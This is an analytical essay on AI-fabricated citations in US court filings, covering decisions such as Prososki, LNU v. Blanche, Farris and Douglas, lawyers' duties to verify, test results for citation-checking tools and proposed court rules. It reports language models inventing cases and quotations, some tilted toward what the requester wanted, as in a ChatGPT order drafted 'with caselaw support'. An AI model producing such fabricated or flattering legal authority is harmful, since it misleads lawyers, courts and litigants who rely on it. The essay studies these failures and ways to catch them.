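The lack of a real source is the clearest difference, but not the only one. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal decided in March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court listed 20 authorities that the husband's lawyer had cited wrongly.

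| What the court found | Number | With invented quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious case | 4 | 3 |
| Incorrect citation | 6 | 4 |
| Real case, misquoted or misdescribed | 7 | 5 |
| Real statute or court rule, misquoted | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 15 |

The lawyer said he had copied carelessly from Westlaw. Careless copying tends to preserve the words and garble the citation number, but most of the errors here were in the words. Only one of the 20 entries, *Schuman v. Schuman*, has a wrong citation as its sole recorded fault. The court accepted that copying could explain "a handful" of the citations, but not the quotations, many of which it couldn't find anywhere in Nebraska law.

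The invented material was also detailed. The lawyer cited "Kennedy v. Kennedy" five times, once with a block quotation, for a ruling that a trial judge must explain why less time with a parent is in a child's best interest. A person could invent all this, but it would take longer than looking for a real case, whereas a model produces a false quotation as easily as a true one.

Many errors of this sort can also appear in a single case. NYSBA reports that in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations. The lawyer argued in defense that "only" 14 of 60 cases were hallucinations. The older appeal briefs had at most about 1.3 detected slips per 100 citations. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a filing with 60 citations would contain fewer than one on average, and the chance of 14 or more would be below one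 in a trillion.

That calculation rules out independent slips, but it doesn't show that AI was responsible. A lawyer who relied on one bad summary, or who was dishonest throughout, could also produce a cluster. Judges are also more likely to write about a filing with 14 fakes than a filing with one, so the published decisions probably exaggerate how often AI errors cluster. Still, AI errors can cluster because a lawyer's single decision to paste in a model's draft unread affects every citation in it, whereas a lawyer who types 60 citations has a separate chance to get each one right.

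The fabrications often favor the person who asked for them. NYSBA quotes a prompt from *Lexos Media v. Overstock.com*, a patent case, in which someone told ChatGPT to play a judge and write an order refusing to strike an expert's report, "with caselaw support". ChatGPT cited a real case but invented favorable statements from it. In *Prososki*, the father wanted more time with his child. His lawyer quoted a Nebraska statute as calling for "frequent, continuing, and meaningful contact with both parents", but the provision he cited lists the child's safety, health, emotional growth and schooling.

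This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, because lawyers have always chosen and stretched authority to suit their clients. Walser's trimmed quotations in *Precision* favored her side too, but she had to start from real passages in judges' opinions, which limited how far she could go. The pattern also has exceptions. Nwaubani cited "Jackson" for the proposition that federal discrimination law doesn't cover temporary workers, then argued that his own client was one. The Fourth Circuit pointed out that this would have been a reason to dismiss his client's case.

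For judges, the most important difference may be that a lawyer using AI can cite invented cases without intending to deceive. Before language models, someone who put an invented case in a brief had normally made up its name, number and holding, knowing they were false. Innocent explanations, such as copying a bad citation from a publisher, were limited. A judge who had ruled out a typing error could reasonably suspect fraud. That inference is no longer safe, because a lawyer can now file a dozen invented cases while believing they are all real, as Schwartz said he did in *Mata*.

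### What a well-formed citation used to show

Judges have usually treated a complete citation in a brief as a small piece of evidence that someone had read the case. To get the volume, page, court and year right, the writer needed the decision or another document that cited it. Adding an accurate quotation and pincite took more work. A writer could fake all of this, but doing so saved little effort and put their career at risk.

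The strength of such evidence depends on how much more likely a well-formed citation is when somebody has read the case than when nobody has:

odds after seeing the citation = odds before × P(well-formed, if somebody read it) ÷ P(well-formed, if nobody did)

A well-formed citation is much weaker evidence that somebody has read the case than it was in 2015. Suppose a judge starts out believing that somebody has read 90% of the cases cited in briefs like this one, which is odds of 9 to 1. If a well-formed citation is 20 times as likely when somebody has read the case, the odds rise to 180 to 1, or 99.4%. But a language model formats citations correctly whether or not the case exists, so if one might have written the text, the ratio is close to 1 and the judge stays at about 90%. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would give the same result.

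Even before AI, a citation did not prove that the lawyer filing the brief had read the case. Lawyers copied citations from earlier briefs, treatises and other judges' opinions, much as medical authors copied references from one another. But a copied citation usually went back to someone who had opened the source, whereas nobody has read a case that AI invented.

The loss also affects careful lawyers. In another case that NYSBA describes, a federal judge in Mississippi distinguished a good, experienced lawyer from "somebody who uses AI to look like one". Their filings may look the same until someone looks up the cases.

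### The case for continuity

Despite these differences, the lawyer's mistake was the same each time, which was not opening the cited cases. Looking them up would have shown that "Eduardo" does not exist, that the quotations in *Prososki* were false, and that a mistyped volume number did not lead to the intended case.

The Nebraska Supreme Court therefore saw no need for a new rule in *Prososki*, holding that existing rules cover fictitious authority "whether through generative AI or not". The lawyer denied using AI and blamed careless copying, a cracked laptop screen and the filing of a wrong draft. The court said its analysis would be the same whether or not he had used AI. It struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred him for discipline. According to Vaquill AI, which relays a local television report, he later admitted in an affidavit that he had used AI, and he lost his license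 to practice, at least temporarily, in April 2026.

The Fourth Circuit also declined to decide whether Nwaubani had used AI. It applied a professional rule against conduct that seriously interferes with the administration of justice. To violate the rule, conduct must be improper, bear directly on the judicial process and taint it more than trivially. The court acknowledged that a mistaken citation doesn't automatically meet this test, but found that citing three nonexistent cases did, because a reasonable lawyer preparing or reviewing the brief should have noticed them. It issued a public admonishment.

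The Ninth Circuit explained most clearly that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a bad brief, not by drafting it, so it generally doesn't matter whether a fabrication came from artificial intelligence or the lawyer's own "natural intelligence". At Sethi's firm, unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments, and the lawyers admitted that they did not normally check the graduates' citations. Sethi would have been just as much at fault if a graduate had made up "Eduardo" without AI.

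Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, compares a lawyer who uses AI to a senior partner, who should always review a junior associate's work. The comparison is right about responsibility but less accurate about the errors. Partners learn what mistakes associates tend to make, and associates hardly ever make up a case. A partner who skimmed a trusted associate's draft for weak arguments in 2015 therefore took a fairly small risk. The duty to review a model's draft is the same, but skimming it that way is much riskier.

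The claim that the same rules apply also needs some qualification. Nebraska forbids lawyers to "knowingly" make a false statement of law. The court wasn't sure that the lawyer in *Prososki* had known his citations were false, but it agreed with other courts that deliberately avoiding the truth is enough, and so is failing to review a brief and verify its law. Most people would call that failure carelessness. Someone who invented a case by hand plainly knew it was false, so "knowingly" clearly applied. Applying the word to a lawyer who believed a chatbot seems to stretch its meaning, though the court could have reached the same result under its rules on competence and diligence.

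The source of an error also matters once a lawyer has to explain it. The Ninth Circuit made an exception for candor, and the sanctions in *LNU* rested mostly on that exception. Sethi and his colleague William Rounds each had to pay $2,500. The court suspended both from practicing before it for six months and ordered them to send its decision to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether AI helped to prepare a filing and, if so, which tool. The court also had its order sent to the California bar.

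Rounds had not signed the briefs but received the same penalties as Sethi. His violation was telling the judges three times that nobody had used AI, minutes before conceding that someone might have. The court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the two had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they first asked to correct the brief. Nwaubani's excuses were no better than theirs, but the Fourth Circuit never found that he had lied, and it only admonished him.

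Courts treat the use of AI as irrelevant when deciding whether a lawyer should have filed the brief, but as highly relevant when deciding whether the lawyer has told the truth since. A lawyer who mistypes a volume number rarely has anything to confess about how it happened, and courts don't order that lawyer to file sworn statements for two years about how they prepare their briefs.

### From fake cases to false quotations

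In *Fletcher*, Elrod observed that hallucinations are now often invented quotations or misstated law attributed to real decisions. If that is right, AI errors are starting to resemble the errors lawyers made before they used AI.

Recent cases fit the description. Every false quotation the court listed in *Fletcher* was attributed to a real decision or to the opponent's real brief. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a dispute over which medication a military health program covers, the plaintiff complained that a government lawyer had fabricated quotations and misrepresented holdings. The court checked and agreed, and its first example was a real 2009 decision about an Army Corps of Engineers permit. A May 2026 Pennsylvania entry in Charlotin's database records one fabricated case and two misrepresented ones.

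But lawyers still cite fake cases. Social Science Space reported that fabricated citations were still the most common type in incidents up to mid-December 2025, two months before *Fletcher*. All three of Nwaubani's bad citations were to nonexistent cases, and the Ninth Circuit found five more citations to nonexistent cases in two of Sethi's other briefs. By October 2026, about 42% of the matters on Charlotin's list involved misrepresented authority. That figure can't show a trend without the same percentage for 2023 and 2024, and Elrod gives no figures for the change either. One matter can also belong to several categories, so misrepresentation could become more common on the list without any decline in fake cases.

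There are several reasons to expect a shift from nonexistent cases to misstatements of real ones, and not all of them involve better models. Tools that retrieve real decisions should leave mostly errors about what those decisions say. Lawyers may also have learned to look up case names. Suppose a draft contains five nonexistent cases and five false quotations from real ones. A lawyer who looks up every name but doesn't read the cases will remove only the nonexistent ones, and judging from the filed brief, the model will appear to make different errors than before. Finally, judges and opponents who now read the cited cases more closely will notice false quotations that they once missed.

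Models have not steadily improved at avoiding invented cases. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o in the test by Liu and colleagues, though that test provides little evidence about tools with a legal database.

If AI errors shifted entirely from invented cases to false descriptions of real ones, the most obvious argument for a difference in kind would disappear, because every cited case would exist. A false description that helps the client would also look much like ordinary advocacy. But errors could still come in bulk and without intent, and a well-formed citation would be even weaker evidence that anyone had read the case, because it would also pass a database lookup. The argument about the filer's fault wouldn't change, since the lawyer would still have filed authority without reading it.

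Even then, the quotations would not match the older human pattern very closely. The misquotations in the briefs from before 2022 changed only a word or two, such as by omitting an "of". The quotations in *Prososki* and *Fletcher* include whole sentences that the judges could not find in the cited decisions.

### A verdict for each type

The table gives the most plausible answer for each type of error. "Same" means that people made that kind of error before language models, not that they made it equally often.

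| Type | The error itself | The process behind it | The filer's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Different, unless it is a garbled real one | New | Same |
| Case-name mismatch | Same for a wrong digit, different for a citation assembled from unrelated parts | Partly new | Same |
| Incorrect pincite | Same | Different, but it leaves no trace | Same |
| Misquotation | Same for an altered word, different for an invented sentence | Partly new | Same |
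| Misrepresented authority | Same | Different, but hard to detect | Same |
| Overruled law or omitted adverse authority | Same | Different, but hard to detect | Same |

The last column covers only the act of filing. Knowingly inventing a case is worse than not reading one before citing it, and so is lying to the court afterward. Both are worse whether or not the lawyer used AI, but AI makes it harder to tell from the citation alone whether the lawyer knowingly invented the case.

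The case for a new kind of error is strongest for nonexistent citations. People occasionally filed them before AI, as in the 2009 order from Puerto Rico, but AI now produces them in quantity for people who mean no harm.

"Kennedy v. Kennedy" shows that the first two types can be hard to tell apart. A Nebraska court decided a case of that name in 2019, but its unpublished opinion doesn't match the citation in *Prososki*, support the lawyer's point, or contain the quotations. The *Prososki* court called the cited case fictitious, which seems right. Family cases are so often between two people with the same surname that a shared case name isn't enough to make an error traceable.

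For pincites and misquotations, the size of the error is a better guide than its type. Sethi's reply brief cites page 1167 of *Bandari v. INS* for a quotation about asylum applicants who forget details. The closest passage is on page 1166, and anyone might be off by one page. The second half of the quotation matches the passage word for word, but the first half replaces the court's "minor inconsistency" about a location with a "failure to remember non-material details". Either a person working from memory or a model could have made that change.

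When a brief misrepresents a real case, even a careful reader usually can't tell whether AI or a person made the error. Sethi's reply brief cites *Singh v. Gonzales* for the idea that small translation errors don't destroy an applicant's credibility, but *Singh* is about a late request to reopen a case. In their written response to the court, the lawyers conceded that AI had probably caused the errors in their briefs. In the same response, Rounds defended *Udo* as the case Sethi had really meant, and said that Udo's family had given the wrong name for the hotel where he was persecuted. Udo himself had given the wrong name. The Ninth Circuit called Rounds's account of the case a "gross mischaracterization" and attributed it to Rounds's own incompetence or deceit.

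## Checking citations: who must do it, and how thoroughly

Under US law, whoever files a brief is responsible for its citations, whether a person or a model produced them. The law gives much less guidance on how thoroughly filers must check them, and judges disagree about how far lawyers may divide the work among colleagues.

### The duties a filer already has

Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry but doesn't mention citations, so it leaves open whether a filer must look up each one. Some judges have answered that question. In *Versant Funding* (2025), which Rodriguez quotes, a Florida federal court told lawyers who draft and file court papers "to carefully check every case citation, fact, and argument".

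Lawyers also have duties under their state's professional rules, which mostly follow a model from the American Bar Association (ABA). Rule 1.1, on competence, requires the knowledge and preparation a case needs, and a comment on the rule extends this to keeping up with relevant technology. Rule 3.3, on candor, forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of law to a court and requires them to correct false statements they have already made. *Fessing Up* (Washington State Bar News, 2025) discusses this duty of correction for inaccurate citations. Rules 5.1 and 5.3, on supervision, require senior lawyers to take reasonable steps to see that junior lawyers and other staff comply.

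Kevins (2026), in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, applied all three duties to a New York law firm defending an architect over a collapsed house. An associate who had joined the bar little more than a year earlier copied much of her brief from one she found on Westlaw and checked none of what she copied. The Westlaw brief came from an unrelated case, where the judge had already condemned its citations to nonexistent cases. Kevins found that the associate, her supervisor and the firm had all breached the duties of competence and candor, and that the supervisor and firm had also breached the duty to supervise.

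The supervisor admitted that he didn't "really know how to use any AI stuff", so Kevins thought he could not supervise an associate who had an AI research tool. That is debatable, because he could have looked up the cases without knowing anything about AI. The associate denied using AI, and a New York City bar committee had addressed her explanation in 2018, concluding that lawyers may copy from someone else's brief without credit but are responsible for any mistakes they copy.

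Under the ABA's main guidance on AI, Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, though anything going to a court needs a review of its citations. The opinion is advisory. NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* is more specific. It advises lawyers to get the original source for every cited case, check the quotations, and have a supervisor sign off in writing. In *Fletcher* (2026), the Fifth Circuit wrote that if ignorance of the risks of unverified AI output was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so".

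### When every cited case is real

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows that confirming that cited authorities exist is not enough, because every authority at issue in the brief did exist. John Farris was appealing the longer sentence he received for leading others in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, which drafted the brief. Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft. The judges first became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

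Three quotations did not appear in the sources Howe cited, and the judges could find nothing similar elsewhere. The brief also misdescribed two cases. It said the court had reversed a leadership increase in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, the court did vacate an increase, but over a counting method unrelated to Farris. The defendant there had also conceded that he supervised others.

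Both cases exist, so a database lookup would not have flagged them. The Sixth Circuit held that this did not absolve Howe, because lawyers must verify the propositions they submit as well as the citations. It added that this duty applies even when a trusted legal publisher sells the tool. Howe had relied on "staff" to supervise the AI's work, but the court said that he or another attorney should have supervised it. He spent six hours on the draft, which was enough time to read the two opinions.

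Lead counsel in *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime* opened the cited cases in Lexis and confirmed that they were real and relevant, but nobody compared the quotations with the opinions word for word. *Reminder* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, uses the lawyers' explanation as a warning. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similarly limited check in *LNU v. Blanche*. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the court said a competent lawyer must do more than confirm that the citations are "real and the subject matter roughly on point".

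The Seventh Circuit took the same view in *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration case from March 2026. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) quotes the court's concern about "trained lawyers failing to check the accuracy of legal citations and quotations". The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Dec* with *Farris* and finds that the courts agree on the duty and differ only on how harshly to respond when a lawyer neglects it.

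### Every signer, or one responsible drafter

These rulings don't establish which lawyer must check the citations when a brief lists several. The District of Columbia's highest local court considered that question in September 2026, in *Douglas v. Deutsche Bank*. A law firm's brief in a foreclosure appeal had cited four nonexistent cases. Loishirl Hall, the lawyer who took responsibility, had found them with Google's AI search tool and never verified them. It was the first appellate brief she had filed. The brief also listed two other lawyers from the firm, but the firm didn't tell the court what they had reviewed. The panel wrote that "every firm attorney who signed the brief bears some responsibility".

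Senior Judge Stephen Glickman joined the order but wrote separately that this should not require every signatory to check every citation. According to ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.'s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations*, he proposed that associates answer for the citations in the sections they draft and that the principal drafter be responsible for cite-checking overall. A trained paralegal could do an optional second pass. His example was a federal prosecutor's appeal brief, which may list the trial prosecutors, their section chief and the US attorney. None of them could realistically check every brief that carries their name. Supervisors would still be accountable if they had neglected training and oversight.

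Rodriguez takes a stricter view. He wants the committee that drafts the federal civil rules to say that lawyers cannot delegate their Rule 11 duties to a paralegal, a computer or even another attorney. In *Mattox*, which Kevins quotes, an Oklahoma federal court likewise held the attorney of record accountable for a filing's accuracy "regardless of degree of involvement".

Part of this disagreement disappears if we separate doing the check from being responsible for it, since a partner can be responsible for a brief that an associate checked. The remaining dispute is about a partner who reasonably relied on a well-trained associate whose check failed. On Rodriguez's view that partner has broken the rule, but on Glickman's probably not. *Farris* seems to fall in between, since the Sixth Circuit would have accepted supervision by another attorney.

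Glickman is right that requiring every signer to check would often waste money. If two people check independently and each misses 10% of the bad citations, together they miss only 1%, so a third full check would catch very little. Also, when several people share a duty, each may assume that another has done it. In *Mata*, LoDuca read the brief for style and left the cases to Schwartz.

However, his scheme relies on the person most likely to trust the draft. In *Douglas*, that person was a lawyer new to appeals who hadn't checked the AI's results. The second pass, which he considers optional, would have caught her mistake. A firm could reasonably require that pass for new lawyers and for any section drafted with AI.

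However a firm divides the checking, it should keep a record. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit ruled that courts may ask whether and how lawyers checked a brief's citations, because the answer reveals no legal advice or work product (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The firm in *Douglas* said it had a policy against drafting with AI, but never gave the court a copy.

Glickman's opinion swaps the error rates for the Westlaw and Lexis tools, a mistake he copied from the Ninth Circuit in *LNU v. Blanche*. ComplexDiscovery caught it by comparing the figures with the original study.

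### What judges expect of the other side

US lawyers must report serious misconduct by other lawyers if they know of it. But they have no general duty to police an opponent's filings, as UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* explains. Judges increasingly expect them to do so anyway. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a Minnesota judge looked up the key cases after the hearing and discovered that one side had cited fakes. She found it troubling that the opposing lawyer had not reviewed the cases. She did not sanction him, but said both sides must do "a basic cite-check" of each other's authorities.

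New York appeal judges were blunter in *Landberg v. City of New York* (2026), where the plaintiff's brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misdescribed ten others. At the hearing, the judges asked both opposing lawyers why they had not reported this. The city's lawyer said she had read the whole brief but concentrated on the issue that affected the city. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, where about half the cited cases were fake or wrongly labelled, a Seventh Circuit panel told the government's lawyer that the government could have been more diligent.

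The law professor Eugene Volokh initially thought lawyers had no obligation to check their opponents' citations. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026), he notes that many citations support minor or uncontroversial points, so an opponent has little reason to look them up. Running a checking tool takes time. Someone then has to examine each alert, rule out typing errors and write up the rest, and the innocent opponent's client pays for all of it. Volokh now advises lawyers to run the tool on opponents' filings anyway, mainly to avoid annoying the judge.

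His original objection is still reasonable, because a duty to read everything would let a careless lawyer create hours of work for the other side. A sensible compromise would be for that side to read the cases that matter to the dispute and only confirm that the others exist. That would have exposed the fake cases in *Landberg*, though perhaps not all the misdescribed ones.

Rule 11 also makes it awkward for opponents to report fake citations. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer, Hillary, who discovers fake cases in a brief by her opponent, Hal. If she wants sanctions, she must first give Hal 21 days to withdraw the citations, and if he does, she cannot file her motion. Judges want opponents to report fakes quickly, but if she instead points them out in her next brief, she gives up her chance to recover her expenses under Rule 11.

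### People without a legal database

Self-represented litigants make the same Rule 11 certification as lawyers, but often lack the means to check their citations. Liu and colleagues note that commercial research services routinely bill up to $100 per query and that the federal courts' records system charges by the page. CourtListener is free but doesn't show whether a decision is still good law.

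This is much less of a problem in Canada. CanLII, a free database that the country's law societies fund through their federation, has nearly complete coverage of court decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore say that verifying a case took only "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge can't assume that checking is so easy, because no single free source in the United States is as complete.

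A US litigant with only free websites can confirm that most cases exist, and can read them. The simplest precaution is to leave out any case they can't open. They would lose some real authorities this way, since CourtListener lacked about 10% of the citations in the older appeal briefs, but other free sites have some of those. Finding out whether a later court has overruled a case is harder, and a judge who applies "reasonable under the circumstances" fairly should expect less of these litigants on that check. None of this helps litigants who don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. Liu and colleagues want courts to put that warning, with instructions for checking, into the guides they already give to people without lawyers.

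### The check, step by step

The steps below start with the quickest, so that a checker doesn't proofread quotations from a case that doesn't exist or is no longer good law.

| Step | What the checker does | Error it catches | Could someone drafting without AI skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | Searches for the case by name, then by number | Nonexistent citation | Usually, if they had read the case |
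| 2. Name against number | Opens the cited volume and page, and compares the name, court and year | Case-name mismatch | Often, if they copied the citation from the opinion |
| 3. Status | Runs a citator and reads any decision it warns about | Overruled law | No |
| 4. Quotation | Compares every word, and reads the sentences before and after | Misquotation | Often, if they pasted it from the opinion |
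| 5. Page | Finds the passage on the cited page | Incorrect pincite | Sometimes, if they noted the page while reading |
| 6. Support | Reads enough of the opinion to see whether it backs the claim | Misrepresented authority | No, but reading the case first did much of the work |

Lawyers who draft without AI usually start from a case and write a sentence about it, so they already know that the case exists and, if they paste carefully, that the quotation is right. With an AI draft the sentence comes first, and nobody has opened the case until someone checks the citation. Steps 1, 2 and 4, which used to be mostly proofreading, now have to be done from the beginning. Copying from someone else's brief always carried the same risk, as the associate in *Cassata* found.

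Step 4 includes the surrounding sentences because an accurate quotation can still mislead, like the one Walser trimmed in *Precision*. The six steps can't reveal an adverse decision that the brief leaves out, so the checker has to research the question again to find one.

The last three steps take the longest, but judges' staff may start with them. The legal writer Bryan Garner reports that Judge Guido Calabresi's clerks begin work on a brief by grading its authorities on whether the brief quotes them accurately and whether they support the lawyers' claim. Lawyers can't establish either of these just by confirming that the cases exist.

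### How well software does the work

Current tools handle the first two steps well and the last two less reliably. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 working as an agent found 84.4% of the planted errors (recall), but only 40.8% of the errors it reported were real (precision). Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 62.8%, and 76.1% of the errors it reported were real. Without search, GPT-5 found only 58.2%, so looking things up accounted for much of its success.

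Every agent except the one built on the smallest model caught more than 80% of the nonexistent citations and name mismatches. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the misquotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong pages. It would probably catch a smaller share of real misrepresentations, since real exaggerations tend to be subtler than planted ones. Weaker models found only about half of the misrepresented holdings.

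GPT-5 also made mistakes that had little to do with law. Of the missed errors the researchers analyzed, 37% happened because it ran out of steps, and another 31% because it stopped early, overlooked material or returned its answer in the wrong format. The typical excerpt had only two citations, so these problems would probably be worse in a full brief.

Missing page numbers explain only part of the trouble with pincites. For the August 2026 study *Is this Citation on Point?*, Apurv Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and either substituted another case or changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then read the text of the cited page and decided whether it supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of the cases swapped in from unrelated documents. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

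The table shows four of the results for briefs.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Good citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 50.8% |

The models often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the same topic. Telling them to check that the cited page itself supported the point raised the share of wrong pages they caught in briefs by 7 to 36 percentage points, but also produced more false alarms. Some of the apparent misses may be defensible, because a nearby page can support the same point. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with the study's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

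Demir halved the number of wrong citations by accepting a model's choice of holding only when a second, cheaper model agreed. A person would have to review the cases where the models disagreed. Models newer than most of these are now available and may well do better, but there seem to be no comparable scores for full citation checking.

### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose a lawyer runs a draft with 40 citations through the two tools that Liu and colleagues tested, and 5% of the citations, or two, are bad. The expected number of misses is

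misses = bad citations × (1 − recall)

That is 2 × 0.156 = 0.3 for GPT-5 and 2 × 0.372 = 0.7 for Claude Code.

Precision falls when there are fewer errors to find, so the false alarm rate has to be calculated separately. About 24.6% of the citations in the researchers' dataset were bad. If the test portion was similar, GPT-5 would have found about 20.8 of the 24.6 bad citations in every 100. At 40.8% precision, it would have raised about 51 alarms, 30 of them false, so it would have wrongly flagged 40% of the 75.4 good citations. The same calculation gives 6.4% for Claude Code. These rates are rough because the researchers counted flagged passages, and one citation can have several.

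The table applies those rates to the 40 citations, and adds a much worse draft with ten bad ones.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Two bad citations** | | |
| Found | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Missed | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| False alarms | 15.2 | 2.4 |
| Chance of missing at least one | 29% | 61% |
| **Ten bad citations** | | |
| Found | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Missed | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| False alarms | 12.0 | 1.9 |
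| Chance of missing at least one | 82% | 99% |

The last row of each half assumes that the tool misses each error independently. With two bad citations, only about one in ten of GPT-5's alarms and about one in three of Claude Code's would be correct, far below their scores in the test.

If a person needs ten minutes per citation, checking all 40 takes nearly seven hours. Checking only the citations a tool flags takes just under three hours with GPT-5 and less than 40 minutes with Claude Code, but the lawyer would still have a 29% chance of filing a bad citation with GPT-5 and a 61% chance with Claude Code. The lawyer who signs should therefore use a tool in addition to reading the cases. An opponent who only wants to know whether a brief deserves a closer look could reasonably rely on Claude Code's flags.

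### Whether new rules would help

Several rule-makers have responded by making filers promise more. Macintosh Zheng describes two Canadian examples, and Demir two American proposals.

| Rule or proposal | What filers must do |
|---|---|
| Ontario | Certify that every authority in their written argument is authentic |
| Federal Court of Canada | Disclose their use of generative AI |
| Texas (proposed) | Represent, by signing, that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
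| State Bar of California (proposed) | Verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, as part of a lawyer's duty of candor |

The Texas proposal covers more kinds of error than Ontario's certificate. The lawyer in *Farris* could have truthfully certified that *Washington* and *Anthony* were authentic, but not that his quotations were. Disclosing AI use is weaker still, because it doesn't show whether the citations are real.

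Macintosh Zheng argues that neither Canadian rule solves the main problem. Self-represented litigants who don't know that AI invents cases will sign a certificate in good faith. Lawyers also sign inaccurate certificates. In *Doe v. University of North Carolina System*, the plaintiff's lawyers had certified that they had verified every statement and citation, but they had not verified their AI software's output. The case, described in Spill's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI Hallucination Errors*, shows that a certificate can fail. It doesn't show how often, because nobody else will hear about it if signing a certificate prompts a lawyer to find and remove a fake case.

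A New York court advisory committee concluded in December 2025 that the existing rules were enough, because anyone who signs a court paper there already certifies that it contains no frivolous legal argument, and lawyers also have professional duties. Kevins relied on those rules in *Cassata* and readily found violations. The committee's reasoning is largely right for lawyers, because a new certificate promising to check citations adds little to a duty they already have. It is less convincing for people without lawyers, who may learn from a clearly worded certificate that AI can invent cases. The certificate would have to explain that risk and tell them how to look up a case.

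Existing rules can also fall short when a court wants to enforce the duty. In *Douglas*, Glickman found that the court's rule on frivolous appeals did not cover briefs, and that the court could use its inherent power only if there was bad faith, which the record did not show. The panel asked its rules committee to look into the matter.

Rodriguez would mainly change enforcement under Rule 11. He proposes four changes:

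- Guidance from the drafting committee that a reasonable inquiry into AI output means confirming that every authority exists and supports the claim, and reviewing the argument itself.
- An objective standard when judges act on their own initiative, which would end the Second Circuit's requirement of bad faith.
- No 21-day withdrawal period for nonexistent authorities. The person seeking sanctions would have to swear to the efforts they had made to find the cases.
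- Power for judges to award the opponent's expenses even when nobody has filed a motion.

The third and fourth would remove most of Hillary's dilemma, since she could report Hal at once and still recover her costs. But the third needs rewording. The draft text exempts only papers with "non-existent legal authorities", so it would probably not cover a brief like the one in *Farris*, where the authorities were real. Rodriguez writes in a note beside it that the change also covers fictitious quotations and "other false representations of law". That is too broad, because an opponent could call any overstated holding a false representation and demand sanctions without warning. This would bring back the problem Schroeder identified in *Golden Eagle*, when judges had to treat close disputes over a precedent as possible misconduct. An exemption limited to invented cases and invented quotations would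 avoid both problems, since anyone can check for those by looking up the source.

Courts could also ask for proof that cited cases exist, rather than accept a promise. After the Sixth Circuit became suspicious in *Farris*, it ordered Howe to supply a copy of every cited authority from Westlaw or Lexis. A rule could require a copy or a working link for each case at the time of filing, and accept free databases so that people without subscriptions could comply. A litigant who believed an invented case was real would then discover the problem while looking for a copy. Some might submit a fake opinion written by a chatbot, as Schwartz and LoDuca did in *Mata*, but a link to a recognized database would be harder to fake. The judge would still have to read the case to know whether it supported the brief.

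## Weighing the harm of a fabricated citation against that of an ordinary error

How much checking a citation deserves depends partly on the harm it would do if nobody checked it. Judges react most strongly to invented cases, but those are also among the easiest errors to expose. A misdescribed real case causes less outrage and is more likely to mislead. A simple formula allows a comparison:

expected harm = frequency × chance of escaping notice × damage if it does + cost of catching the rest

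"Escaping notice" here means the judge rules before anybody spots the error. The table covers three types of error in 10,000 citations. All the inputs are invented, though the $3,000 cost of exposing a nonexistent case is similar to the fee awards discussed below.

| | Wrong volume number | Nonexistent case | Misrepresented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of escaping notice | 80% | 5% | 70% |
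| Damage from each one that escapes | $50 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of catching each of the rest | $25 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Total damage from errors that escape | $800 | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Total cost of catching the rest | $100 | $57,000 | $4,500 |
| Expected harm | $900 | $77,000 | $144,500 |

The misrepresented cases do nearly twice as much harm as the nonexistent ones, although there are half as many of them. About three-quarters of the harm from nonexistent cases comes from having to expose them, while almost all the harm from misrepresented cases comes from the ones that nobody exposes. The wrong volume numbers do very little harm, because a reader can still find the right case.

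The result depends on assuming that both kinds of false authority mislead a judge equally badly. An overstated holding is often fairly close to the truth, and the judge might have ruled the same way without it. If each undetected misrepresented case does less than about $10,400 of damage, the nonexistent cases become the bigger problem. Nobody has measured these quantities in real courts.

The table also leaves out the cost of checking accurate citations, which people have to look up too once fakes are common. A one-minute lookup for each of 10,000 citations would cost $50,000 at $300 an hour. Reading every case to see whether it supports the brief would cost far more, but lawyers were already supposed to do that before AI.

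### What it costs to expose a fake

Rodriguez divides the harm from invented cases into four kinds: wasted time and money, damage to the reputations of judges and courts, lost chances to make a credible argument, and damage to the integrity of the law. Only the first can be roughly measured in money, because courts sometimes order the filer to pay the opponent's legal fees.

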